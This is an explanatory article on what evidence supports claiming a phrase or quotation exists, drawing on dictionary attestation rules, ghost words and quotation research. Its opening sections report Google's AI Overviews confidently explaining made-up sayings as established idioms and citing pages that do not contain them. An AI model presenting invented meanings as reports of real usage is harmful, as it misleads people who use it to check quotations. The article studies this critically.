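# What evidence an AI should have before asserting that a phrase or quotation exists

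## What it means to say that a phrase or quotation exists

An existence claim is a statement that some phrase, saying or quotation is real. People sometimes make such claims outright ("that's an old sailors' proverb"), but more often they imply them, for example by explaining what a proverb means. Dictionary editors and quotation researchers make existence claims in their work, and both have working rules about what evidence they need first. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions in prose now make them too, from memory or after a quick search, and have sometimes said that a saying was real when the person asking had just invented it.

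### The badger episode

The best-known example, from April 2025, involves AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google puts at the top of many search results. The author Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios had noticed that typing a made-up phrase into Google with the word "meaning" after it produced an explanation. Greg Jenner tried this with a sentence of his own, "You can't lick a badger twice", and posted the result on the social network Bluesky. Tangermann quotes it in *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice*. The "idiom" supposedly means that "you can't trick or deceive someone a second time" once they have fallen for a trick.

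Other people soon found their own examples. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports an explanation of "You can't golf without a fish" in which the golf ball "might be seen as a 'fish' due to its shape". The software developer Simon Willison asked about "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got a paragraph on the limits of individual effort, with links to two pages. Both pages were about "black swans", a term for rare and damaging events, and were unrelated to the supposed saying.

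Tangermann's article includes two explanations of "the bicycle eats first". One treats it as a playful reminder to cyclists to eat enough carbohydrates, and the other as a metaphor for learning to balance before trying anything harder. Speakers mostly agree on what an established saying means, so two unrelated explanations are decent evidence that the system was working out a meaning from the words each time, without any record of people using the phrase.

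The reporter for Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) tried some more invented phrases. Google explained those as well, and one results page also carried a notice that the search had found no results for the exact string. A reader of that page had a confident definition and, next to it, a fairly strong hint that there was nothing to define. (Only a hint, since people say plenty of things that never reach a web page.)

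Engadget seems right that the error was to assume the question concerned an established phrase. The badger answer is quite a good guess at what somebody would mean by the sentence, and there is a case for offering guesses of that kind. But the word "idiom" presents the guess as a report of how English speakers talk. This matters because many people use a search engine to check a quotation or find something they half remember, and they have no way to tell whether they are reading a report or a guess.

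Google's spokesperson told Android Authority that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, the company's systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available. The company also said it had made changes to keep AI Overviews from appearing over "data voids", subjects with little useful web content. A year earlier, after the feature gave a run of odd answers at its American launch, Google (2024) had listed better detection of nonsensical queries among its fixes. The problem has shrunk in places but persists. *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI Overviews still often appear when Google cannot match a query to any page. For one random made-up query, the Overview suggested a typo or stray keyboard input and did not claim that the phrase existed.

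### Models, retrieval, corpora and attestation

Engineers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and the model produces sentences by making such predictions repeatedly. Training produces a very large set of numbers but, in general, no copy of the text that the model could search. The model may be able to recite a famous line, but it cannot look up whether a given line ever appeared in the training text. It has learned many patterns, including that in ordinary text a meaning nearly always follows the words "the saying so-and-so means".

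With retrieval, other software fetches documents, usually through a search engine, and passes them to the model to draw on before it answers. Google's AI Overviews work this way. Google says it combined a customized language model with its ordinary web ranking systems and built the feature to show only information that top web results support. That support can be weak. For Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, journalists searched for "milk the thunder meaning" and got an explanation that cited an article on strange English phrases. The article explains "steal someone's thunder" and, separately, "crying over spilt milk", but it does not contain "milk the thunder".

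A text corpus is a collection of texts, usually large and searchable, that people study to see how a language works. Engineers sometimes call a model's training text a corpus as well, but a dictionary editor, unlike a model, can go back to the corpus and read the line in which a word appears, along with who wrote it and when. Merriam-Webster's *How a Word Gets Into the Dictionary* reports that the company's collection contains nearly 17 million citations, each an example of a word in use that somebody picked out by hand.

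Dictionary editors call such examples attestation, meaning recorded evidence that someone has used an expression. Merriam-Webster's entry for *attestation* covers both the act of proving that something exists and the proof itself, as in the earliest attestation of a term in print. The evidence is usually printed, but research dictionaries may also use oral evidence, according to a guide from K-State Libraries. Most importantly, another person must be able to check it. A language model's statement that a phrase is common doesn't meet this condition, however often the model is right, because it provides no record to check.

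According to the American Heritage Dictionary (2022), to *attest* a word in linguistics is to confirm its "existence, usage, or currency", for instance by recording it in writing. In the badger case, it matters a great deal which of the three an AI asserts in its answer, even though they look like near-synonyms.

### Four claims in one sentence

Somebody who calls a saying real may be making any of four claims:

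- An occurrence claim: this string of words has appeared somewhere, in speech or writing, at least once.
- A use claim: someone has used the expression to convey its meaning.
- A currency claim: the expression is established among some group of speakers.
- An attribution claim: a particular person said or wrote these words.

If an expression is current in a group, members of the group have used it, and if they have used it, it has occurred. The reverse does not follow, because an expression can occur without anyone using it, and members of a group can use it without its being current there.

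"You can't lick a badger twice" now exists in the weakest sense, that someone has written it down, because every article about its being fake prints it. Prone's Irish newspaper column, *Badger-licking test proves AI is not as smart as it's cracked up*, is one example. But Prone was mentioning the sentence, that is, talking about it. To use it, a person would have to say it to a friend who was about to try the same con on the same victim, and mean it. Someone may have done that by now, as a joke. The sentence would then have been used, but it would still be far from an idiom, which is what the AI Overview called it.

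Because of this gap between use and mention, counting appearances of a string is a poor way to find out whether people use it. Wiktionary's criteria for inclusion require uses "conveying meaning". The distinction is not always sharp. James Murray, the first editor of the *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED), made up some of its illustrative sentences when readers had sent in no suitable ones. Examining the OED's *Glossary*, part of an Oxford research project on the dictionary, retells a family story about his example for a sense of *arrival*, "the new arrival is a little daughter". In the story, Murray wrote it at the bedside of his wife, who had just given birth to a girl, so the invented example was also true. Even so, a sentence that an editor composes to illustrate a word is weak evidence that anyone else uses the word that way.

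Claims of occurrence and use, once true, stay true. A claim of currency needs both a date and a group. The date is needed because currency can lapse. In *Investigating Nonceness*, the linguist David Crystal cites a study by John Algeo of 3,565 words that dictionaries of new English recorded from 1944 onward. A generation later, 58 percent of them were missing from dictionaries and had presumably dropped out of use. It would be odd to conclude that those words had never existed.

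When specialists write that an expression does not exist, they usually mean that it fails a stricter test than occurrence. In 1886 the philologist W. W. Skeat told the Philological Society about what he called ghost words, coinages that come from the blunders of printers and scribes or from the imagination of editors and have "no real Existence". Every ghost word occurs on some page, but nobody meant it.

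*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), a benchmark that tests language models on Persian idioms and proverbs, uses "exist" in a similar sense. It defines "figurative hallucination" as producing or endorsing expressions that sound idiomatic but "do not exist as authentic figurative expressions" in the language. In one task, a model had to supply an idiom for a person who feels superior to others. The expected answer translates as "a special thread spun separately", but the model offered "a mouse in a haystack", which the annotators marked as an invention. The model never said that this was a Persian idiom, but it implied as much by offering the phrase in reply to a request for one.

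In their definition, "authentic" in effect means in common use. Two native speakers with expertise in figurative language confirmed that none of the fake idioms in the test appear in dictionaries or in natural usage. That is a reasonable standard for idioms, but the wrong one for judging whether anyone has ever used a phrase, since some Persian speaker may well have put those words together once, and two annotators could not rule that out.

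Whether a phrase is correctly attributed is a separate question from whether it is in common use. If the attribution is true, the phrase has occurred at least once, because the named person said or wrote it, but other people may never have repeated it. A saying can also be in common use and attributed to the wrong person.

### A word with one author

Two words in the OED show the difference between occurrence and use. *Wealsman* appears in Shakespeare's *Coriolanus*, which is evidence that the word was used, though the dictionary's editors had found no other example. The verb *implank* appears in John Florio's dictionary of 1611 and, so far as they knew, nowhere else, which is evidence of little more than occurrence. The editors marked the two cases differently, with one mark for a word that has a single example in context and another for a word that has none. The glossary of *Examining the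 OED* calls words like *implank* "dictionary words" because the only evidence for them is in other dictionaries.

Crystal lists four things that a word with a single recorded instance might be: an ordinary word that happens to have left no other trace, a new word that had no chance to leave one, a nonce-word that its author coined for the occasion and didn't plan to reuse, or a mistake. Readers can seldom tell which from the instance alone. The first three satisfy a use claim, but only the ordinary word clearly satisfies a currency claim, and a mistake satisfies neither.

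More examples help only if they are independent, meaning that they come from different people who didn't copy each other or a shared source. For years, the OED had only two quotations for *noonshine*, a playful word for a midday snack, both from Jane Austen's letters of 1808. Its editors have since added one from the *Washington Post* of 1993, but that article refers to Austen's usage, so the three quotations are evidence of only one independent user. The OED's two quotations for *dashingness* are also from one writer, Elizabeth Bowen, but an ordinary web search finds other people using the word.

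A word like *wealsman* is unusually easy to attribute because the line that proves its use also identifies the user, but that line does not prove that Shakespeare coined the word. Wordsworth (2010), in *Mind your language*, describes finding *gentilitious* in an 1834 travel book and being ready to credit its author with inventing it, except that Sir Thomas Browne had used it in the seventeenth century. Evidence that someone used a word doesn't show that they used it first, because an earlier use may not have been found yet. OED editors know how incomplete the evidence can be. According to Wordsworth, their files include a word, *usurance*, that has lacked a second example since 1912.

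### A family catchphrase

Natalia Ginzburg's memoir *Family Lexicon* (1963) is built around the sayings of her Italian family. In a passage that Biblioklept's *All inextricably linked to those words and phrases* (2023) reprints, Ginzburg imagines herself and her siblings lost in a dark cave or among millions of people, where one of the old phrases "would immediately allow us to recognize each other". One such phrase is "Most eminent Signor Lipmann", which reminds them all of their father complaining that he had heard that story far too many times. A reviewer for Bookforum writes that only initiates fully understand this language.

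A family saying is current within the family, because its members share it, repeat it over decades and know at once what it means. Dictionary editors look for widespread use, so they would rightly leave it out. "That's a saying in our family" and "that's a saying in Italian" both claim that a phrase is current, but if only one family uses the phrase, the first claim is true and the second is false.

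People can easily misjudge which group uses an expression, even when they belong to that group. In The American Scholar's *Family Language*, the writer Ralph Keyes recalls that his mother called the solid parts of soup *gumyak*. Keyes long thought the word was Yiddish, but he found it in no Yiddish dictionary because his mother had made it up. He was right that the word was in use and mistaken only about how many people used it. An AI system that finds a private expression on somebody's web page could make the same mistake, and it wouldn't know who coined the expression.

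Private words sometimes spread. Wiffle, the brand of plastic ball, began as one family's word. But wanting a word to spread is not enough. The biologist Richard Dawkins and his wife called petty, rule-bound officials *dundridges*, after a character in a novel, and in a 2013 memoir Dawkins asked readers to use the word and "give it currency". He used it in public himself, and people online mocked it. By Keyes's account, it found little resonance outside the Dawkins household. A search for *dundridge* would therefore find real uses, perhaps nearly all by Dawkins, and many passages that only discuss the word, but these would not show that it is current in English.

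Family expressions can be quite well attested without print if someone collects the evidence. *Gordon* (Robertson, 2006) describes a study in which four families near Washington recorded the parents' conversations continuously for a week. In one household, a three-year-old had coined *buppie* for a coming tantrum, and the recorder picked up the father muttering to himself, "Please, no buppie." The linguist Cynthia Gordon, who helped transcribe the tapes, could therefore show that the word had passed from the child to an adult who used it in earnest.

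### A proverb that nobody has written down

Suppose people in one county have repeated a proverb for a century and nobody has recorded it. The claims of occurrence, use and currency are all true of the proverb, but none of them is attested. A person who searched every text in the world and concluded that the proverb did not exist would be wrong.

Collectors have found many sayings that people used in speech but that apparently had never been recorded. In the mid-1940s, members of the American Dialect Society, led by Margaret Bryant, began writing each proverb they heard on a slip of paper. They had 150,000 slips by 1980, according to *American Heritage* magazine. The *Encyclopedia of the Great Plains* gives 250,000 references for the whole effort, which it dates from 1945 to 1985. The resulting dictionary, Mieder, Kingsbury and Harder's *A Dictionary of American Proverbs* (1992), has more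 than 15,000 sayings, and its publisher says thousands of them had never been recorded before.

The editors removed many duplicate slips when compiling the dictionary. A reader looking up a proverb doesn't need the duplicates, but they are the most valuable part of the collection as evidence. A single slip shows only that a collector heard one person say something proverb-like, while ten slips from ten places show that the saying was in circulation. American Heritage's figure implies about ten slips for every proverb the editors kept, but the slips were surely spread unevenly, and there may be little evidence that some of the newly recorded sayings were in circulation.

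A record of speech also has to preserve who heard what from whom. The catalogue entry for Ó Conaire, Delaney and Delaney's *Proverbs* (2018), an item from an Irish folklore collection, lists the pupil who wrote the proverbs down (Nellie Delaney), her school in County Galway, and the man who told them to her (John Delaney). Even these few details let a later researcher ask whether two records of the same proverb go back to the same informant.

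### A real remark under the wrong name

"Well-behaved women seldom make history" passes every test for whether a phrase exists. It has appeared on T-shirts and coffee mugs, and people who wear or repeat it mean something by it. Some of that merchandise credits it to Marilyn Monroe. Snopes' *Did Marilyn Monroe Say, 'Well-Behaved Women Seldom Make History'?* traces it instead to the Harvard historian Laurel Thatcher Ulrich. Harvard Gazette's *Ulrich explains that well-behaved women should make history* (2007) places it in a scholarly article from the 1970s about funeral sermons for Christian women.

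An AI that called "Well-behaved women seldom make history" a well-known saying of Marilyn Monroe's would be right that it is well known, and could cite many web pages in support. Those pages are good evidence that the saying is widely used but very weak evidence that Monroe said it, because people who copy a slogan copy the name with it. A thousand copies of one mistake therefore count as one source. Laurel Thatcher Ulrich's article, in which the sentence appears, settles who wrote it, however many pages credit Monroe.

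Even a correct attribution can mislead readers about what a quotation originally meant. Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Well-behaved Women Seldom Make History* gives the rest of Ulrich's sentence as "against Antinomians and witches, these pious matrons have had little chance at all". (Antinomians were religious dissenters in Puritan New England.) Ulrich was writing about virtuous women whom historians had overlooked, but on a T-shirt the opening words generally encourage women to misbehave. She wrote the words, but the saying as people now use it is in some sense not hers, and a reader will usually take an attribution to cover the meaning as well as the words.

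### What each claim needs

An occurrence claim needs only one passage or recording that other people can inspect. For a use claim, someone also has to read the passage to check whether its author used the expression or only mentioned it. An attribution claim needs a source that connects the words to the speaker, preferably one from before the saying became famous. Currency is harder to establish, because it depends on how many people use an expression, in what group, and whether they came to it independently. An OED editor interviewed for Spotlight's *Which words?* wants evidence from "a variety of independent sources", a phrase that doesn't specify how many sources or over how many years.

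## How dictionary editors decide that an expression is in use

Fiona McPherson, who has worked on the OED since 1997, says "there's no magic number" of examples an expression needs and that editors look for "breadth and depth" (Bailey, 2022, *From aardvark to woke*). Wiktionary, an online dictionary written by volunteers, sets the number at three. Editors at both follow much the same steps because they are trying to avoid the same few mistakes.

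### From a first sighting to an entry

The work starts when somebody notices a word. From 1857, volunteers read books for what became the OED and copied useful sentences and their source details onto slips of paper. Volunteers still send in examples, but the staff also keep a "monitor corpus" of about 16 billion words from web pages. They update it monthly and compare recent months with the whole to see which words are becoming more frequent. They also track words that people look up on the OED's website and fail to find, though a failed lookup shows only that somebody expected the word to be there.

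An example usually has to be in writing so that other people can check it. Bernadette Paton, an Australian editor, told Bailey that she knew she had used certain expressions in the 1970s but had "no way of pinning it down". Her colleague Danica Salazar, who is from the Philippines, had the same trouble with "very traffic", which people there say when the roads are congested. She knew it was common but couldn't find it in writing until the OED began quoting Twitter, where a search gave hundreds of hits in one day.

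The editor then reads each example in context to see whether the writer is using the word to mean something. Merriam-Webster calls this criterion "meaningful use" and says the "longest word in the dictionary" fails it. People produce that word only as an example of a very long word, never to talk about what it supposedly names, so the company leaves it out. OED editors also want a word to be "unselfconsciously used with the expectation of being understood", according to Pleming in *'YOLO', 'mansplain', 'clickbait'*. If writers always explain the word, the editors conclude that it isn't yet in general use.

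Editors also consider who uses the word, where and for how long. Oxford Dictionaries' *How do you decide if new words should enter the dictionary?* calls for use by a variety of sources, "not just by one writer". Merriam-Webster's editors look for use that spans industries or regions and continues over time.

Editors wait when they have too little evidence for an expression. Wiktionary's page on the Oxford English Dictionary quotes the OED's statement that such words "remain on the watch list for continued monitoring". Merriam-Webster's editors keep the citations and review them for the next edition. According to Jenkins Law Library, OED editors may leave out a word with only one known example, but they keep the example in case others surface. The euphemism "what the what" went onto the OED's list after somebody heard it in a children's cartoon. About five years later, Paton drafted the entry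 and watched about 30 episodes of the comedy *30 Rock* looking for the first use.

Drafting an entry is partly a second round of research. Oxford University Press (2008) says its new-words team starts with an essentially blank page and adds a pronunciation, an etymology, a definition and a paragraph of quotations. In Vice's *Why the Oxford English Dictionary Declared 'YOLO' and 'Clickbait' to Be Words*, Jonathan Dent, the editor in charge of new words, says that a first draft of one meaning takes half a day to a day. Other editors, etymologists and bibliographers then spend six months to a year improving it, and they sometimes find something the drafter missed. For example, McPherson had traced "burner phone" to the television series *The Wire*, but Paton then produced an earlier example from a rap track.

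### How many uses, and over how many years

Oxford once published a numerical rule of thumb, under which editors could include any word that appeared five times, in five different printed sources, over five years. Tes' *How new words get into dictionaries* (2006), by the dictionary editor Faye Carney, quotes the rule from the Ask Oxford website. According to the website, a word was often "generally current" long before the five years were up, and editors then included it as quickly as possible.

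Taken literally, this is not a very good test. Five newspapers that print the same agency report are five printed sources, and a word can "appear" in all of them without anyone using it. Many newspapers have printed the sentence about licking a badger twice, so it might well qualify by 2030. Oxford's editors surely didn't apply the rule that way, but the wording leaves the two most important checks to their judgment, whether people use the expression and whether the sources are copies.

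The waiting time has varied a good deal, even within Oxford. Oxford Dictionaries says that editors used to wait two or three years before adding a word to a print dictionary, but gave this up because words now spread so fast. For the OED, Dent told Vice that most contemporary words need at least ten years of demonstrable use, though five is acceptable in some cases and slightly less in a very few. Smithsonian Magazine's *Here's How the Oxford English Dictionary Chooses New Words* gives one exception, *livermorium*, a chemical element whose name dates only from 2012. The editor whom Spotlight interviewed said that five to ten years was typical, but that "Covid-19" went in after four months. These exceptions seem reasonable, because the wait is meant to show whether a word will last, and editors have other grounds for expecting the official name of an element or a pandemic disease to do so.

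The amount of evidence editors expect also depends on how many people speak that variety of English. The OED has added Bermudian words such as *greeze*, a large and satisfying meal. Salazar pointed out that Bermuda has 65,000 people and that "you cannot expect the same amount of evidence" from them.

| Standard | Number of uses | Spread | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OED | No fixed number | A variety of independent sources | Usually ten years, sometimes five or less |
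| Merriam-Webster | No fixed number | People across industries or regions | Long enough to exclude a passing fad |
| Oxford's rule of thumb, 2006 | Five | Five printed sources | Five years, with exceptions |
| Wiktionary | Three, unless use is clearly widespread | Different people, not copying | One year, with exceptions |

### Wiktionary's test, condition by condition

Wiktionary's volunteers can't rely on a trained staff's judgment in the same way, so they have written down more of their rules. Under Wiktionary's criteria for inclusion, an editor can show that a term is attested by showing that it is in clearly widespread use, or by finding at least three independent uses that convey meaning, in durably archived media, with at least a year between the earliest and the latest. Carney quoted almost the same test in 2006, and Wiktionary's *Requests for verification/Non-English* still included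 it in late 2025.

The "clearly widespread" option lets editors accept a word like *table* without finding three quotations. But the claim that a word is widespread is only an assertion, and if several editors challenge it, somebody has to produce the quotations.

Durable archiving helps ensure that people can inspect the evidence later. Books and magazines qualify, as do audio and video recordings of verifiable origin if they are durably archived. Messages on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, qualify up to 21 February 2024. Other online-only sources may count if editors agree after at least two weeks of discussion, and anyone citing one should link to an archived copy. OED editors, by contrast, readily used Twitter. When Bailey visited in 2022, posts carried a date and time and nobody could edit them.

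Even a printed source can be lost. More than 50 OED entries cite *Meanderings of Memory*, a book published in London in 1852 under the name "Nightlark", as a first or early source. The present editors could not find a copy and in 2013 asked the public for help. Without the book, nobody can check whether the quotations were copied accurately.

Wiktionary's phrase "conveying meaning" excludes bare word lists, remarks about a word's form, definitions on their own and made-up examples. A passage that includes a definition can still count. Wiktionary's example is a sentence from an imagined account of a boat race in which the crew raise the jib, with a short explanation of *jib* in brackets. The sentence counts because its writer is telling readers about the race. An OED editor would presumably accept it too, but would also look for writers who use the word without explaining it.

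Editors require uses to be independent so that they don't count one use twice. Two passages by the same author count once, and so do two quotations or translations of a single original. As a rough rule, the uses should also be in different sentences, but this is harder to apply to proverbs than to words. Everyone who uses a proverb repeats the same sentence, so a new use looks just like a verbatim quotation. An editor has to read the surrounding text to see whether the writer applied the proverb to a new situation or copied a passage that contains it.

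The independence rule covers copied text but not influence, so two novelists who picked up a phrase from the same television program still count separately. That seems right, because nearly everybody learns words from somebody else, but it means three independent uses may all have the same recent origin.

Wiktionary doesn't explain why it requires three uses. One use might be a slip or a word coined for the occasion, but three people are much less likely to make the same slip. The one-year condition excludes words that people use only briefly. The policy calls this threshold "somewhat arbitrary" but says it works well in practice.

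If an editor doubts that an entry meets these conditions, the people who want to keep it have to find the evidence. The doubter marks the entry and opens a discussion. If nobody has produced the citations after more than a month, an editor may close the discussion and delete the entry. If somebody produces them and nobody challenges them for more than a week, the entry can stay. A deletion therefore means that volunteers did not find enough evidence in time, which does not prove that the word was invented.

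### New words and thinly documented languages

A very new word can't have been in use for a year, so Wiktionary waives the one-year condition for "hot words", meaning words whose known durably archived sources all date from the last two years. A word that first appeared in a book on 1 July 2023 had until 1 July 2025 to meet the one-year condition. All the other conditions apply from the start.

The minimum of three uses applies only to languages that are well documented on the internet. For other living spoken languages, one use or one mention is enough. For an extinct language, the minimum is one use in a source from the time, or one mention. When an entry relies on a mention, it has to name its source and carry a notice about how little evidence there is, and the editors who work on the language should keep a list of reference works they trust.

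The exception exists because a strict test would exclude most of the vocabulary of some languages. If the only record of a language is a missionary's word list, editors cannot find three independent sentences containing a given word, even if its speakers used the word every day. The drawback is that any error in the list also enters the dictionary.

Wiktionary's discussion of a very long word for blueberry pie in Ojibwe, an Indigenous language of North America, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a word is in use. One editor easily found the word on sites that weren't dictionaries, but thought that nearly everyone using it had chosen it for its length. Another reported that almost all the Google hits were sites about long words. That editor suspected that the normal word was the much shorter *miini-biitoosijigan*, which had very few Google hits and was missing from the *Ojibwe People's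 Dictionary*. If so, counting web pages would favor the long word over the one people normally use. Either word needed only one source, but the Ojibwe editors had not drawn up a list of trusted sources, so it was unclear whether the source they had was acceptable.

In 2019 a Wiktionary editor challenged a batch of entries for Old Prussian, an extinct Baltic language, that did not match the old word lists. Wiktionary had *kams*, for example, where the only source had *camus*, given as the word for a bumblebee. Another editor thought *kams* was probably a modern scholar's reconstruction, and an online copy of the vocabulary did print such reconstructions alongside the recorded forms. A discrepancy like this tends to come to light when there are three independent sources, but when there is only one, somebody has to go back and read it.

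### The badger saying under the test

Suppose that in December 2026 a Wiktionary editor searches for "You can't lick a badger twice" and finds fifteen pages. All fifteen are hypothetical.

| Kind of page | Found | Convey the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| News reports about Google's mistake | 6 | 0 |
| Explanations of the "idiom", with made-up examples | 3 | 0 |
| Jokes | 2 | 1 |
| Sincere uses | 4 | 4 |

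The news reports mention the sentence but don't use it. The explanations are definitions with invented examples, which the criteria exclude whether a person or a machine wrote them.

One of the jokes is a cartoon of a man approaching a wary badger with his tongue out, captioned "You can't lick a badger twice." The cartoonist takes the words literally, so the cartoon isn't evidence for the idiom. The other is a comedian's post about an uncle who fell for a fake bank email last year and deleted the next one. The comedian uses the same sentence to mean that nobody can fool the uncle again, and the criteria don't exclude humorous uses.

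The sincere uses are a forum post about a landlord's second attempt at the same trick, a newspaper column from September 2025, a reprint of that column in another paper, and a novel from October 2026 in which a shopkeeper says the sentence to a swindler. The reprint is a copy, so it doesn't count. Including the comedian's post, there are four independent uses.

The column and the novel are in print, but the forum post and the comedian's post are online only, so editors would have to agree to accept them. The saying needs three uses, so it passes only if they accept at least one of the posts. It meets the one-year condition because the column and the novel are more than a year apart, and it is in any case new enough to count as a hot word until about April 2027.

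Only two to four of the fifteen pages remain, and whether the saying passes depends on a discussion about archiving. Even a pass would not make Google's April 2025 answer correct, because all these uses came after it. Three uses would also be weak evidence that the saying is common among English speakers. That claim would need something closer to Wiktionary's other option, clearly widespread use.

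### Ghost words

Professional dictionaries have printed words that would fail this test. The best known is *dord*, which Webster's *New International Dictionary* defined in 1934 as a term for density in physics and chemistry. In 1931 the dictionary's chemistry editor had sent in a slip reading "D or d", meaning that the letter could stand for density. Merriam-Webster's *How a Ghost Word Appeared in the Dictionary* explains that staff typed headwords with a space between the letters to leave room for stress marks, so somebody took the slip for a single word with one space missing. The pronunciation editor supplied a pronunciation, and the etymologist let the word through. An editor caught the error in 1939 and marked the correction urgent, but *dord* stayed in the dictionary until 1947.

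As Snopes notes, the entry had no etymology and no example of use. A single request for a quotation would probably have kept it out of the dictionary. Each specialist seems to have assumed that someone else had checked that the word was real. The pronunciation editor's work was not evidence that the word existed, because anyone can work out a pronunciation from the spelling.

*Abacot* was one of the ghost words that Skeat complained of in 1886. hellog's *#5800. ghost word* (2025), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English, reprints the passage. Webster's dictionary had defined *abacot* as a cap of state, shaped like two crowns, that English kings once wore. The real word was *by-cocket*. James Murray left *abacot* out of the OED and wrote an article explaining why. A rival dictionary then gave the word 27 lines, mainly to quote Murray's reasons for rejecting it, and added a picture.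 Skeat thought even this entry gave a mistake more of a record than it deserved.

The first edition of the OED ended with a list of spurious entries, but the second edition merged all 83 of them into the main text, according to the Oxford English Dictionary's *OED2 Introduction*. The online edition now has an entry for *abacot*. This helps a reader who meets the word in an old book and needs to learn that it is an error, but it also means that finding a headword in the OED doesn't settle whether anyone used the word, so the reader has to read the entry.

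Skeat defined ghost-words narrowly, as forms with "no meaning whatever". He told a story about a newspaper that meant to report Sir Robert Peel out with friends shooting pheasants, but printed "fiends shooting peasants". He called these misprints rather than ghost-words, because *fiends* and *peasants* are real words. By the same reasoning, an invented saying made of ordinary words is not a ghost-word. It is also harder to catch, because its words, such as *lick* and *badger*, are in every dictionary, while a reader who looks up *dord* in other dictionaries will find nothing and may become suspicious.

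Another of Skeat's examples shows that an explanation of a word is weak evidence that the word exists. Most editions of Walter Scott's novel *The Monastery* contained the question "dost thou so soon morse thoughts of slaughter?" Two readers wrote to the journal *Notes and Queries* to explain *morse*. One derived it from an Old French word for the powder that primes a gun, and the other from the Latin for "to bite". The second reader also argued that a misprint could hardly have gone unchallenged for fifty years before millions of readers. But the word in Scott's manuscript was *nurse*. Both etymologies were plausible, and the argument against a misprint had some merit, but neither reader had a second example of *morse*.

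### Entries planted to catch copyists

Some false entries are deliberate. The *New Oxford American Dictionary* of 2001 included *esquivalience*, "the wilful avoidance of one's official responsibilities", which its editors had made up. They distributed the text electronically, which made it easy to copy, and the word's appearance in a rival dictionary would have been evidence of copying. The trick became public in 2005.

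The trap relies on the same reasoning as the independence rule. If nobody uses a word, a second dictionary's editors can hardly have found it by reading, so they must have taken it from the first dictionary. Agreement between dictionaries may therefore be no better evidence than a single dictionary. *GHOST WORDS*, an article from the journal *Word Ways*, says that well-known dictionary makers copied many of the errors that the OED lists as spurious.

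Wiktionary's main test works well against planted entries, because definitions don't count as uses, however many there are. The exception for thinly documented languages is more vulnerable, since it accepts a word based on a single mention. In 1903 Rupert Hughes's *Music Lovers' Encyclopedia* listed *zzxjoanw* as a Māori word for a drum, and later editions kept it into the 1950s, although Māori does not use the letters *j*, *x* or *z*. An invented word like this could survive much longer in a language whose spelling was less familiar. Wiktionary asks for a list of trusted sources, which offers some protection, but only if the people compiling the list know the language.

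### Evidence for a word and the decision to include it

Editors also leave out many expressions they know are real. Merriam-Webster says that words too local or specialized for its dictionary are "still real words", and *How New Words Get Added To Dictionary.com* makes the same point about words missing from that site. Editors decide whether to include a word based on the evidence, but also on the dictionary's purpose and available space.

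A senior editor at Collins told World Wide Words that the company looks for enough uses, in enough sources, over a long enough period, and that a word generally needs more hits to enter a smaller dictionary. A word can therefore be in the large Collins but not the small one. Oxford's online dictionary of current English drops obsolete words, while the OED never removes an entry, even a mistaken one. Its editors kept *astirbroad*, an entry since 1885, after discovering in 2019 that it was a typesetter's error in a seventeenth-century book.

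Dictionaries also omit expressions for reasons unrelated to how much evidence there is. Wiktionary excludes phrases whose meaning is the sum of their parts, so it has no entry for "green leaf", though many people have written it. The OED generally leaves out proper names and, according to Wiktionary, has no entry for Amsterdam. Carney recalls that the OED's first edition rejected *appendicitis*.

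An entry with dated quotations is therefore strong evidence that people have used an expression, because readers can check them. An entry without quotations is weaker evidence, as *dord* shows. The absence of an entry is still weaker evidence that an expression isn't in use, especially for the informal phrases that people tend to ask search engines about. Oxford University Press's *10 highlights from the March 2026 Oxford English Dictionary update* (2026) lists among the additions "ah sure look it", which Irish speakers use to express resignation. The OED's first quotation for it is from 1986, so for forty years anyone who concluded from its absence that it wasn't a real phrase would have been wrong.

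## How quotation researchers establish who said what

A dictionary editor can usually write an entry without knowing who used the word first, but a quotation researcher has to identify who said the words if possible. Some people who ask "who said it?" only want to know whether the person credited with the words said them. Most want to know who said them first, which is much harder to establish.

Fred Shapiro and Garson O'Toole have done much of the recent work on English quotations. Shapiro, a law librarian at Yale, edited *The Yale Book of Quotations* (2006) and its successor, *The New Yale Book of Quotations* (2021). O'Toole, who has a doctorate in computer science and writes under a pen name, runs the website Quote Investigator. Their collaboration began in 2007, when O'Toole found the supposed Chinese curse "May you live in interesting times" in a book from 1944, six years before Wikipedia's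 earliest date, and Shapiro replied that the Yale book already cited a use from 1939. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The New Yale Book of Quotations Is Published*, O'Toole then bought the book, began going through its entries, and started his own site three years later.

### From a quotation to a dated page

Researchers first search large archives of dated text, such as ProQuest, Newspapers.com and Google Books. Rotella (2006), in *Can a Book of Quotations Include Cher, MC Hammer*, reports that Shapiro considers ordinary web searches unreliable for quotations and distinguishes them from databases that hold images of the original printed pages. Quotation websites often give only the words and a famous name, without the date, place and surrounding text that usually come with a page image.

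People change quotations as they repeat them, so the researcher searches for several wordings. The researcher then looks at the actual page of the earliest result, because database dates can be wrong and Google Books shows only a few lines of many works still in copyright. Each citation on O'Toole's site, Quote Investigator, ends with a note on how he checked it, and the site's *About* page explains that "verified with hardcopy" means he obtained the book or periodical. If the result is a scholar quoting someone, Duke University Libraries advises following the scholar's citation back to the original letter, diary or speech.

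Next, the researcher compares the date and place with the supposed speaker's life, and with any story about how the person came to say it. Reference books used to credit "Go west, young man" to John Soule, an Indiana editor who supposedly published it in the *Terre Haute Express* in 1851. Shapiro told Visual Thesaurus that his research assistant read the whole year's issues and couldn't find it. Most unsuccessful searches prove less than this one, because it covered exactly where the words were supposed to be. Shapiro now credits Horace Greeley, the New York newspaper editor.

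Finally, the researcher writes down what is still uncertain. O'Toole says that investigating a single quotation may take many hours, and he has more than four thousand partial investigations on file.

### "Justice delayed is justice denied"

*The Oxford Dictionary of Quotations* used to call this maxim a late-twentieth-century saying, and the first use listed in *The Oxford Dictionary of Proverbs* was from a Nairobi newspaper of 1999. In *You can quote them*, a column for Yale's alumni magazine, Shapiro describes how a few minutes of searching two newspaper databases turned up a use from 16 March 1868, when the British politician William Gladstone ended a speech on Ireland with those words.

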